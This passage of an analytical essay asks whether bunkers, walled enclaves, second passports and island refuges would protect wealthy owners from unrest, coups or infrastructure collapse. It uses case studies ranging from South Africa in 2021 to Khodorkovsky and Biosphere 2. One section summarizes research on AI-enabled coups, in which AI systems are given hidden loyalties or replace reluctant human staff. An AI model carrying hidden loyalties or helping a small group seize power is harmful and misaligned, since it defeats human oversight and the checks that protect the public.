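São Paulo, Brazil, is a similar example. In *City of Walls* (2000), the anthropologist Teresa Caldeira used the term "fortified enclaves" for private, enclosed and guarded places to live, shop, work and relax. Rich families had moved into towers and walled estates in districts such as Morumbi, sometimes right beside a favela, so rich and poor lived closer together than before but with a barrier between them. Residents still relied on maids, porters and guards from poor neighbourhoods, and the enclaves controlled their comings and goings. Caldeira also described disorder inside the walls, where teenagers from wealthy families vandalised their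 own estates and drove without licences. Her main objection was that people who withdraw behind walls give up a shared public life, but her account also supports the view that the arrangement suited its residents well enough to spread.

Evidence on whether gates reduce crime is mixed. Lynn Addington and Callie Rennison (2015) found less burglary in gated communities than elsewhere, using the US national survey of crime victims. Gregory Breetzke, Karina Landman and Ellen Cohn (2014) found more burglary in and around gated communities in Tshwane, the South African municipality that includes Pretoria. In a very unequal city, walls may attract burglars by suggesting there is something to steal, or people may build walls where burglary is already common. Neither study could assign gates at random, so neither can establish which explanation is right. Burglary is also a poor guide to riots, because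 burglars look for easy targets and crowds may not.

### Eight days in July 2021

South Africa also had riots in July 2021, after former president Jacob Zuma went to prison. Looting and arson spread through the provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng for more than a week, and over 350 people died. The police could not contain the violence. Guards and armed residents blocked the roads into many suburbs and in some places held off crowds without police help, so private security did protect many homes.

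Private protection did much less for the places those homes depended on. Rioters damaged about 160 shopping centres, although South African malls routinely employ guards. Arsonists burned lorries on the motorway between Durban and Johannesburg, which then closed, and a major refinery in Durban shut down. People queued for food and fuel even in comfortable suburbs that no crowd had entered. Private protection also created a new danger. In Phoenix, near Durban, more than 30 people died in violence linked to residents' roadblocks, and some private guards were involved. Calm returned after the government sent in the army, authorising the use of 25,000 soldiers.

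The households behind the walls then shared the economic cost. A panel appointed by the president reported that the unrest cost the economy an estimated 50 billion rand, over $3 billion at the time. The state-owned insurer Sasria, which covers riot damage, needed more than 20 billion rand of public money to meet its claims. Before the end of the month, the president also brought back a monthly payment of 350 rand for people without an income. Rich taxpayers helped to fund both, even if no rioters had come near their homes.

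An enclave in South Africa or Brazil depends on workers and institutions outside it. Cleaners, nurses and guards commute in, courts uphold the owner's title, and banks process the guards' wages. Even a safe room of the kind Fortified Estates builds depends on outsiders, because waiting inside is a good plan only if the police eventually arrive. In *Apocalypse now?*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who has advised rich survivalists and written a critical book about them, told Baxter that "successful prepping is a team sport", because neighbours who can't survive will come to the bunker door.

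Staff can also endanger their employer long before any collapse in which guards might turn on him or her. Philip Grindell, who heads the threat-advice firm Defuse Global, told Newlands (2026), in *CEOs spend more on personal security as threats 'on the rise'*, that wealthy families used to ask about home security and travel but now ask whether a former employee or a member of the household staff has a grievance. Grindell sells advice on this problem, but his description is plausible, since an unemployed former employee already knows the house.

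South Africa is also an imperfect comparison because its unemployment is chronic, and many of the people affected have never had a formal job. Mass unemployment caused by AI could quickly hit people with degrees, mortgages and experience of organising. They might be less likely to loot a shopping centre and more likely to elect a government that taxes AI companies heavily, in which case the owner would have little need for guards. AI-run cameras and robots could also replace some of the porters and guards who commute in. The owner would then rely less on poor neighbours and more on electricity, networks and repair technicians.

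### What companies spend on guards

American rules require listed companies to disclose executive perks worth more than $10,000, so there are figures for executives' everyday protection but not for bunkers. Among 90 large companies, the share that paid for a chief executive's personal security rose from 30.0 per cent in 2023 to 37.8 per cent in 2024 and 44.4 per cent in 2025, according to a summary of the study in *CEO Security Perks Increasingly Prevalent Among Large-Caps* (Morrison, 2026). These companies' financial years end between March and November, so the rise in 2024 came entirely before the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, that December, although many accounts link the increase to his death. The study itself, *Prevalence of CEO Personal Security Perquisites Continues to Rise* (Eastman and Broaddus, 2026), found that the increase continued at a similar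 pace after he was killed, with a rise of 6.6 points in 2025 compared with 7.8 the year before.

The pattern is the same in a larger sample, the companies in the S&P 500 share index, which Chen (2026) covers in *Early Look* using filings up to early April 2026. The share of companies that gave security perks to at least some executives rose by 5.5 points in 2024, to 33.5 per cent, and by 4.3 points in 2025, to 37.8 per cent. Thompson's killing may have had more effect on how much companies spent. Among those that paid for security, the median cost rose by 9 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025, to $130,468, although it had risen by 42 per cent in 2023. A few companies reacted with much larger increases. Edison International, a Californian electricity company, raised its spending from $94,276 to over $4.5 million after the killing and the Eaton and Palisades wildfires.

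Technology companies spend far more than the median. The table uses figures from Meta, Observer's *How Much Big Tech Companies Spend to Protect Their CEOs* (2026) and Mint's *Meta's Zuckerberg's $25 mn security bill is 9x Amodei of Anthropic*.

| Executive | Company | Latest yearly cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | $22.5 million | Includes a $14 million allowance but not private flights |
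| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | $8.8 million | Includes transport |
| Elon Musk | Tesla | $4.8 million | Only part of his total security costs |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $4.0 million | Includes private flights and drivers |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $2.75 million | Excludes $97,055 of private flights |
| Tim Cook | Apple | $1.68 million | Nearly half is private flights |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic | $1.29 million | Guards, home security and transport |
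| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | $85,000 | Personal security |

The ranking is rough because the companies count different things. OpenAI has disclosed no comparable figure for Altman. Zuckerberg's costs, the largest in the table, fell by about 8 per cent in 2025, from $24.4 million. Even so, Meta spends more than eleven times as much on his protection each year as the $2 million that Hubbard says the Kauai shelter cost. If spending reflects concern, these companies are much more concerned about immediate threats from stalkers and attackers than about the end of society.

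### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3.40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It hit the gate and started a small fire, which security guards put out, according to Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*. Nobody was hurt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters less than two hours later. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

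Federal prosecutors allege that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). One of the two attempted-murder counts concerns a security guard. He has pleaded not guilty, and his parents said he had recently had a mental health crisis. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

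The attack is poor evidence that unemployment is driving people to violence. According to court papers reported by Fortune (2026), officers found the accused carrying a document that discussed AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Titled "Your Last Warning", it allegedly called for killing and other crimes against the heads of AI companies and their investors. It also listed names and purported home addresses, according to Local News Matters. Someone with these beliefs has a reason to look for particular people, and those with well-known addresses are easier to find.

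Two days later a passenger in a car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people but released them without charges, and by 20 April investigators had not established that the house was the target, so this may not have been an attack on Altman.

Other threats are harder to assess. Anthropic has disclosed several incidents, including an alleged threat against Dario Amodei, according to Mint. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that threats against AI executives have risen sevenfold in 2026, but if there were only a few the year before, a small increase in number would be enough to produce that multiple.

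At Altman's house, private guards put out the fire, but police made the arrest and a court held the accused without bail. Without working police and courts, the guards would have had to prepare for him to return.

### No day on which to leave

A refuge is useful only if its owner goes there. Varsavsky could name the events that would send him to his ranch, such as an invasion, because they happen on a particular day. Rising unemployment would make it harder to decide when to leave, because the rate rises by fractions of a point each month and economists argue for years about the cause.

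Suppose a chief executive faces a 0.2 per cent chance each month of a serious attack if he stays in the city. He doesn't want to give up his company and his friends, and he would accept a risk of 0.5 per cent to avoid a month of exile. He therefore stays this month, and the same reasoning keeps him there next month. Over five years the chance of at least one serious attack is

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

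Each of the owner's decisions made sense given his preferences, but his remote house has not protected him. He would do better to spend the money on guards where he already lives, as the companies in the table do.

An executive who resigned and flew to an island might also have to pay for his own guards. Meta and Anthropic pay to protect Zuckerberg and Amodei because they run the companies. Zuckerberg could easily afford his own guards, but a less wealthy executive might not be able to, especially if mass unemployment had also cut the value of his shares.

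The risk might jump suddenly, as it did in South Africa, and finally give the owner a clear reason to leave, but by then the road to the airport may be closed. Hubbard told Baxter that most billionaires would rather have a shelter at each property, so that a disaster doesn't catch them in the wrong city. That solves the problem of distance for a riot lasting a week. But if mass unemployment lasted ten years, the owner would still have to come out, and he would face the same voters and the same tax bill.

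## Would a refuge or a second passport protect its owner from a seizure of power?

An elected government may tax an owner heavily, but it normally leaves him his liberty and most of his property. Rulers who no longer answer to courts or voters can take both. A refuge gives him little protection from them because it stands on some state's territory. A land registry records who owns the estate, border officers decide who may travel to it, regulators can freeze the accounts that pay the guards, and air traffic controllers can keep the owner's jet on the ground. Whoever seizes the state gains these powers. They can also cut off a bunker's supplies and wait for the owner to come out, without having to break in.

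A second passport helps only if the owner leaves in time, has money the new rulers can't reach, and finds a government willing to protect him.

### Fewer people to give a warning

Dictators have always depended on soldiers to shoot and officials to process arrests, and some of these people refuse. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the British research group Forethought, advanced AI could remove much of this dependence. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, or someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI powerful enough for a coup. The argument is about future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, so nobody has yet observed such a coup.

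In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson described three routes to a seizure of power. Plotters could subvert the existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

Reluctant accomplices can help someone who plans to flee by leaking the plot. In July 2016 a Turkish army major told the intelligence service about a planned coup hours before it began, and the plotters had to start early. The coup failed overnight, but soldiers had already occupied Istanbul's main airport and stopped flights. A plot with fewer human members would have fewer people to leak it, and an owner might first hear of it when the airport closed. Fugitives have also escaped because a border guard took a bribe or looked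 away, which an automated system checking faces and passenger lists might not do.

If an elected leader removed checks on their power one at a time, people would have years to get out. But a sacked judge or a new surveillance law may look like ordinary politics, so deciding when to leave would be as hard as it is when unemployment rises slowly.

### Khodorkovsky and the Ritz-Carlton detainees

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia in 2003 and could have afforded a house in any country. In July prosecutors arrested his business partner, Platon Lebedev. Khodorkovsky then travelled to the United States but returned because he did not want to become an exile. On 25 October armed officers arrested him on his private jet while it refuelled in Siberia. He spent ten years in custody, and the authorities auctioned Yukos assets to state-owned energy firms,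 according to The Moscow Times (2011).

Foreign courts helped Khodorkovsky slowly and only in part. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights in February 2004, and it ruled in May 2011. The court found that Russia had held him in degrading conditions, according to a summary from his own side, Khodorkovsky.ru's *European Court Finds Grave Violations of Fundamental Human Rights* (2011). In *Case of Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), the court found no violation of the rule against restricting rights for hidden purposes and dismissed his claim for financial losses.

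The Saudi elite had less warning. On the evening of 4 November 2017 the state news agency announced a new anti-corruption committee under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and a Saudi-owned channel began reporting detentions later that evening (Human Rights Watch, 2018). The New York Times reported that the authorities had closed the airport for private planes. They turned the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh into a prison for princes, ministers and businessmen. A month later the attorney general said the authorities had frozen the bank accounts of 376 people (AFP, *Most detained in Saudi purge agree to cash settlements*, 2017). By the end of January he put the value of settlements from the anti-corruption drive at $106.7 billion (BBC, *Saudi anti-corruption drive generates $106bn in settlements*).

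Some of the pressure was physical. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites a New York Times report that at least 17 detainees needed hospital treatment, although Saudi officials denied any abuse. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, who was also detained, held much of his fortune in foreign companies, including Citigroup and Twitter. This gave him little protection while he was held in the hotel, because a prisoner can be pressured into signing away foreign assets as easily as domestic ones.

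Guards did not help either. Prince Miteb bin Abdullah had commanded the National Guard, a large armed force separate from the regular army and far more powerful than any billionaire's security team, until the king dismissed him by decree on the night of the arrests. The authorities detained him with the others and released him after a settlement reportedly above $1 billion, according to The New Arab's *Saudi prosecutor*.

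### Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Nevzlin

Vladimir Gusinsky owned most of Media-Most, the company behind the independent Russian television channel NTV, which criticised the war in Chechnya. In June 2000 he had a villa in Spain and an Israeli passport, and he was outside Russia when prosecutors summoned him as a witness. He went back and, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), they arrested him as soon as he arrived. An acting minister offered to drop the charges if he sold Media-Most to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set.

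Gusinsky's second passport counted against him, as a prosecutor later defended his detention partly on the grounds that a man with dual citizenship could have escaped abroad. After three days the investigator let him out of prison but made him promise not to leave the country, and then refused his requests to travel. Gusinsky signed the sale agreement on 20 July. Six days later the investigator dropped the case and lifted the travel ban, and Gusinsky left that day. Media-Most then refused to honour the agreement, claiming duress.

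Russia pursued Gusinsky abroad with a new fraud charge and an international warrant. Spanish police arrested him in December 2000, and after ten days in prison he paid bail of $5.5 million and moved to house arrest in his villa. In April 2001 a Spanish court refused to extradite him, partly because the sale agreement had an annex promising to end his prosecution, a document most fugitives would not have. Gusinsky said that one of the two signatures on it belonged to a member of the Russian government. Managers appointed by Gazprom took over NTV the same month, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

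Greek police also arrested him at Russia's request in 2003, and a Greek court also refused to hand him over. The European Court ruled in his favour in 2004 and awarded him 88,000 euros in costs, according to RFE/RL's *Strasbourg Court Rules Russia Violated Tycoon's Rights* (2004). By then he was living between Israel and the United States.

Boris Berezovsky, a businessman with a large stake in a television channel, left Russia in 2000 and stayed away when prosecutors summoned him that November. Britain gave him asylum in 2003, which ended Russia's attempt to extradite him. He sold his television shares, and from 2001 his former associate Roman Abramovich paid him and a partner a further $1.3 billion. But exile was not entirely safe. In 2006 two men poisoned Berezovsky's associate Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in a London hotel bar, and a British public inquiry later concluded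 that Russia's security service had probably directed them. Berezovsky lost a huge lawsuit against Abramovich in 2012 and died the next year, deep in debt.

The closest comparison with Khodorkovsky is Leonid Nevzlin, another major Yukos shareholder, who moved to Israel in 2003 and became a citizen. In 2008 a Moscow court sentenced him in his absence to life imprisonment on charges he denies, and Israel's Supreme Court rejected a petition to extradite him. Both men had the same enemy and much of their wealth in Yukos, but Nevzlin remained free.

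| Owner | Where he was when the state acted | What he kept | What he lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodorkovsky | Russia, after coming back | Some money abroad, and his freedom after ten years | Yukos |
| Nevzlin | Israel | His freedom and money abroad | Yukos |
| The Riyadh detainees | Saudi Arabia | In most cases, freedom after a settlement | Cash, property and shares |
| Gusinsky | Russia, after coming back | His freedom and homes abroad | Media-Most |
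| Berezovsky | Abroad | His freedom and the money from his sales | His television stake and his influence |

Khodorkovsky and Gusinsky were both safely abroad shortly before their arrests and chose to return. They had the means to flee but were unwilling to abandon a company or accept that the danger was real, and a better house abroad would not have changed that.

All the Russians in the table lost their companies, because pipelines and television studios can't be moved abroad. They kept only money that had already left the country. In 2016, for example, an Irish judge released about €100 million of Khodorkovsky's money that the Irish police had frozen. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the main Yukos shareholders about $50 billion, but Russia refused. An American founder whose fortune consists of shares in one American company would be in a similar position.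 He could sell some of them and move the proceeds abroad before a seizure, but the value of the rest would depend on the new rulers.

These few cases can't show how often flight succeeds. They also make it look more effective than it is, because Russia in the early 2000s had limited power over Spain, Britain and Israel.

### New Zealand as the host

New Zealand, which often comes up in stories about billionaires' exit plans, closed its border just before midnight on 19 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Citizens, permanent residents, most other holders of residence visas and their close families could still enter, but owning a house there gave nobody that right. In 2016, Altman's backup plan for a pandemic had been to fly there with Thiel. Thiel could have entered as a citizen, but Altman would have needed a special exemption, unless he had a right of residence that nobody has reported.

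Even New Zealand citizens soon had trouble getting in, because the government required arrivals to isolate in hotels and rooms ran short. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's rationing of rooms had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to come home.

A rich foreigner can now buy a right of residence in New Zealand fairly quickly. Since April 2025 the Active Investor Plus visa has required applicants to invest NZ$5 million (about US$2.9 million) for three years in riskier assets such as managed funds, or NZ$10 million for five years in a wider range that includes bonds. According to Immigration New Zealand's *2025 changes to the Active Investor Plus Visa and statistics post-change*, officials had received 949 applications under the new terms by September 2026, 305 of them from Americans, and had approved 496. The previous version of the visa attracted 115 applications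 in two and a half years, but it cost up to three times as much and required an English test, so the rise doesn't show that people have become more frightened.

The cheaper option requires only 21 days in the country over the three years, according to the migration trade site IMI Daily's *Wealthy People Want to Come Here*. This makes the visa convenient but a weak defence against a sudden coup. Someone who spends the minimum time there has a chance of

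21 ÷ 1,095 ≈ 0.019, or about 2 per cent,

of being in New Zealand on a given day. On the other 98 per cent of days he would still have to get out of wherever he was.

New Zealand has banned most non-resident foreigners from buying homes since 2018. An exception that took effect on 6 March 2026 lets holders of investor visas own one home worth more than NZ$5 million. *Detailed information for investor visa holders buying a house in New Zealand* (2026), from the government's land agency, LINZ, lists the conditions. They exclude much of what the buyer of a refuge would want, such as rural land above five hectares, seafront plots above 0.2 hectares, and land on most of the smaller islands. A buyer who wanted 20 hectares of rural land for NZ$17 million would have to qualify under another rule by moving to New Zealand to live.

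So far, buyers have mostly used the exception to buy expensive houses in popular places. In *Election 2026* (2026), the managing director of the estate agency New Zealand Sotheby's International Realty counts 174 sales above the threshold since March, 32 of them to investor-visa holders. About three-quarters of the sales were in Auckland or the Southern Lakes, the region around Queenstown. He wants a lower threshold in other regions, so he has a reason to present the numbers as disappointing.

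These rules may not last. Before the November 2026 election, New Zealand First, a party in the governing coalition, promised to double the wait for citizenship to at least ten years, in *NZ First Announces Immigration Reform Policies* (2026). The coalition finished one seat short of a majority, according to Yeni Şafak's *New Zealand coalition loses majority in final election count*, and stayed on as a caretaker while talks began. Such changes might worry an investor halfway through the wait, though someone who is already a citizen has little reason for concern.

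### The sanctions on Alexander Abramov

New Zealand's response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows how quickly a host country can change its treatment of foreign owners. Alexander Abramov, a Russian co-founder of the steel company Evraz, owns a NZ$50 million lodge at Helena Bay, on the northern coast. The Northern Advocate reported that the government had no power to freeze his assets in the first days of the war. Parliament passed the Russia Sanctions Act in March, and on 11 October the government named Abramov among 51 oligarchs on a new sanctions list, according to 1News' *Govt sanctions Russian billionaire with Northland links* (2022). The Otago Daily Times reported that the measures included a travel ban on him and his family and covered their aircraft and vessels.

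His representatives said he had played no part in the invasion and had not lived in Russia since 2016. The foreign minister, Nanaia Mahuta, replied that a businessman with his links to the Russian elite had the influence to speak up, according to Newshub (2022). His connections still made him a target for the host country.

On 6 March 2025, a later foreign minister approved Abramov's request to lift the sanctions, and cabinet ministers agreed to revoke them in April. Officials redacted parts of the published cabinet paper, MFAT's *Russia Sanctions Amendment Regulations (No 2) 2025* (2025), so the full reasons are not public. Abramov never lost ownership of the lodge, and NBR's *Russian billionaire 'humbled and grateful' NZ sanctions lifted* reported that its refit would go ahead. But he could not legally travel to it for about two and a half years, so it was useless as a refuge during that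 time. An American billionaire with close ties to people who had seized power in Washington might face similar sanctions.

### Rivals, and governments that want the technology

Forethought names the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, so the person who seizes power could be a refuge owner's business rival. Before the seizure, a rival can't stop anyone from leaving because he has no border police. Afterwards, he might let a competitor go into exile as long as the competitor's company stayed behind. Russia let Gusinsky go once he had signed over Media-Most. A house and a passport abroad are valuable in that kind of bargain because they give the loser somewhere to go.

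A government that wants the technology may be less willing to let people leave. Sutskever had this danger in mind when he proposed a bunker for OpenAI's scientists. But a bunker would gather the people the government wanted in one place, while the data centres that run their models remained outside. Governments and employers can also restrict travel before anyone tries to leave. In March 2025 the news site The Information reported that some staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely because the company's owner was holding their passports. A second passport kept at home would help in that situation, but not against an exit ban enforced at the airport.

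If the seizure of power happened in the United States, New Zealand would be an awkward place to run to, because the two countries share intelligence and have an extradition treaty. Kim Dotcom, the German founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, got New Zealand residence in 2010 through an earlier investor scheme. In January 2012, at the request of American prosecutors who accused him of copyright crimes, police landed helicopters at his mansion near Auckland and found him in a safe room. New Zealand's electronic spy agency had also monitored him unlawfully, for which the prime minister apologised. The safe room delayed the police by only minutes, but independent courts let his lawyers fight extradition for more than twelve years before a minister signed the order in August 2024, which he also challenged. New Zealand law forbids extradition for political offences, so a fugitive from a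 coup would have a stronger case than Dotcom, provided the New Zealand government was willing to offend the new rulers.

The United States can also make life hard for people it never extradites. In August 2025 it imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over his work there. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that he could no longer use most bank cards, although he was living in Europe. Russia had no such power over Gusinsky. Money in a foreign bank would be much less useful against rulers who controlled the dollar.

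### If no state stands outside

Davidson asks whether a few people could use AI to seize power over one country "or even the world". If they seized the whole world, a second passport would not protect its owner, because the same rulers would control every border. A second passport could also fail without a world government, if one state became so strong that no other dared to shelter its enemies.

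The owner's remaining option would be to hide. Saddam Hussein, the deposed Iraqi president, lasted about eight months before American soldiers pulled him out of a hole near a farmhouse in December 2003. Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, survived for almost ten years after the attacks of September 2001. He gave up telephones and the internet and relied on a trusted courier. American intelligence officers followed the courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where walls up to 18 feet high helped convince them that someone important was inside.

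## Could a refuge keep its owner alive and in charge through a long infrastructure collapse?

In an infrastructure collapse, the owner of a refuge has to keep a small community fed, powered and healthy without outside help, perhaps for years. He also has to persuade armed employees to keep obeying him when he can no longer pay them. Both jobs get harder with time, so a refuge that works well for three weeks may fail in its second year. Secrecy and foreign passports matter less than they do in a seizure of power, because nobody would be hunting him.

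### Which supplies run out first

The table lists the approximate needs of a refuge housing 20 people, including staff, that uses 10 kilowatts of electricity on average, about as much as eight American homes.

| Supply | Three weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 260 kg | 4.6 tonnes | 46 tonnes |
| Water | 21,000 litres | 365,000 litres | A well or spring |
| Diesel | 1,400 litres | 25,000 litres | Impractical, so solar panels and batteries |
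| Medicine | An ordinary supply | A large store and a refrigerator | Few drugs that still work reliably |
| Spare parts | Almost none | Oil, filters and belts | Whole replacement machines |

Food is one of the easier supplies to store. An adult who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day, mostly rice and beans at about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, needs about 230 kilograms a year. Rice and beans packed without oxygen keep for decades, although they lose vitamins. Water is also manageable. A tank the size of the one in Zuckerberg's Kauai plans would last 20 people more than three years at 50 litres per person per day.

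Filtered air matters less than bunker advertisements suggest. Baxter reports that Hubbard's better shelters can supply it for 30 days, which would be useful if smoke from a burning city or radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant drifted over. In an ordinary blackout, the outside air is fine and occupants don't need to filter it.

For a healthy household, fuel is usually the first limit. A diesel generator produces about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so an average load of 10 kilowatts burns

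10 × 24 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 69 litres a day.

A year's fuel weighs more than four times as much as a year's food for the same people. The fuel also spoils after about a year unless someone treats and filters it, and a generator that runs constantly needs an oil change about every 250 hours, or 35 times a year. Solar panels need no fuel and can last 25 years, but their batteries and the electronics that convert the current often need replacing after 10 to 15 years. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff (2022) points out that solar panels and water filters on private islands need regular servicing. He thinks billionaires who live there depend more on complex supply chains than other people do.

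For anyone already ill, medicine is the first supply to run out. Many tablets work for years after their official expiry date, but insulin needs refrigeration and lasts two or three years at best, and a person with type 1 diabetes dies within weeks without it. Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's electricity in September 2017, and some areas waited almost a year to get it back. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018), a survey of 3,299 households, attributed about a third of the deaths that followed to delayed or interrupted medical care, even though Puerto Rico was receiving help from the rest of the United States throughout.

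A doctor on staff can do only a limited amount without outside supplies and hospitals. In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the sole doctor at the American station at the South Pole, found a lump in her breast during the months when aircraft can't land there. She took a sample from it herself and began chemotherapy with drugs dropped by parachute. A plane evacuated her in October. In a general collapse, a refuge would have no airdrops and no hospital to send patients to.

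### Growing food behind a sealed door

Some owners and sellers expect to replace stored food by growing more indoors. The longest test of this idea took place in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building of about 1.3 hectares in the Arizona desert, financed by the Texan billionaire Edward Bass. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. Two of them, Silverstone and Nelson, reported in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (1996) that 2,000 square metres of crops supplied about 80 per cent of the crew's nutritional needs.

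The crew grew about 86 varieties of plant, and pests still did serious damage. Broad mites attacked the potatoes, beans and peppers, and cockroaches ate the ripening sorghum. The crew released six species of predatory mite, but none established a large enough population. The glass and its steel frame blocked more than half the sunlight, and the weather was unusually cloudy. Crew members lost between 10 and 20 per cent of their body weight, most of it in the first six months, and spent about 45 per cent of their time growing, processing and cooking food. A billionaire's household would have to do the same work or bring people to do it.

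According to *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar*, oxygen also ran low, falling from 20.9 per cent of the atmosphere to 14.2 per cent after 16 months, and the project had to add more. Microbes in the building's rich soil consumed oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it first. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* also mentions a slow leak. The designers had not foreseen the reaction with the concrete, and an untested private bunker could easily have a similar fault.

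Hunger made the crew harder to live with. The botanist Linda Leigh recalled that some members served uneven portions to see whether the first people in line would take the biggest, according to the Associated Press' *Food Shortage Fed Tension in Biosphere 2*. She said the hardest part was "dealing with seven other people". The crew split into factions, though Nelson has said nobody sabotaged the work. They were volunteers who knew when they would leave, and they could get outside help. When Jane Poynter injured a finger two weeks into the experiment, she went out for surgery and came back.

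Later experiments went more smoothly but were shorter. A second Biosphere 2 crew reportedly grew all its own food in 1994, but stayed for only six months. In Beijing, two crews of four took turns living in a sealed 160-square-metre habitat for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The longest single stay was 200 days, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. In another Chinese test, lasting 180 days, the crew's food fell from about 2,600 kilocalories a day in the first month to 2,000 in the fifth (*Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*). The organisers controlled the rations, so this doesn't show that the crops failed.

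Nuclear submarines make their own oxygen and fresh water and have almost unlimited power, so food usually limits the length of their patrols. American missile submarines carry about 90 days' worth. HMS Warspite set a record of 111 days submerged in 1982 and 1983, and British press reports since 2023 describe missile patrols of about six months. The crews are young, selected and trained by the navy, and under military discipline, and their submarines return to a dockyard afterwards.

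The claims made for the Survival Condo in Kansas go far beyond what any of these tests has achieved. Osnos reported in 2017 that the silo held enough food and fuel for its 75 residents for five years. Fish tanks and hydroponics were also said to be able to sustain it indefinitely. Biosphere 2 used 250 square metres of crops per person, and at that rate 75 people would need roughly 18,750 square metres to grow four-fifths of their diet. The silo has about 15 floors of 170 square metres each, or 2,550 square metres in total, including the bedrooms.

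Strong lamps and stacked trays could shrink the area, but they need electricity. A daily diet of 2,200 kilocalories contains 2.56 kilowatt-hours of energy. Suppose lamps and plants together convert 1.5 per cent of the electricity into edible food, which is a generous assumption. Each person then needs

2.56 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 170 kilowatt-hours a day,

and 75 people need a constant supply of about 530 kilowatts. That is roughly the average output of one full-sized commercial wind turbine, or some 3,650 litres of diesel a day. Vegetables and fish from a small indoor farm would add vitamins and variety to stored rice, which is worth having, but the residents would still be living on the stored rice.

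Biosphere 2 used even more power, although its crops grew in sunlight. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* reports that its generators supplied 700 kilowatts on average and 1,500 at peak, partly to cool a glasshouse in a desert. A settlement on Mars would face these problems with no breathable air outside.

### Why a large island does better than a hole in the ground

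A large island already has farms under natural sunlight, open air, hospitals, power stations, and millions of people with different skills. The sea keeps out refugees and, with strict border controls, infections. Up to a point, the islanders can also replace a dead dentist or a broken pump without outside help, which a household of 20 can't do.

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have ranked island nations as refuges for humanity. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 national indicators into a score from 0 to 1 for each nation's suitability as a refuge in a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scores highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

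Boyd and Wilson then considered disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear war whose soot cools the planet. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. They first reduced each island's food production by the losses that a climate and crop model predicted, and kept the islands that would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. Then they compared countries on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, health security and political stability. In an early version of the figures, which they later revised slightly, Australia had an average rank of 2.1 among eight island nations, New Zealand 2.5 and Iceland 2.8. Even in the worst case, a 61 per cent loss of crops, New Zealanders would have enough to eat, Wilson said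 in The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023).

A refuge buyer could easily read too much into these rankings, which compare countries and concern disease and loss of sunlight. When Boyd and Wilson looked at New Zealand more closely, they found that its main weakness was the loss of trade, which an infrastructure collapse abroad would cause. Wilson warned against "a false security for New Zealand". Boyd and Wilson's online summary of the research lists imports that the country would struggle to replace, including valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber and electronics. Foreign specialists often fly in to repair essential machinery, and some major banks keep operating data on computers overseas. Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand could end up with something like an eighteenth-century farming economy if critical parts failed one after another.

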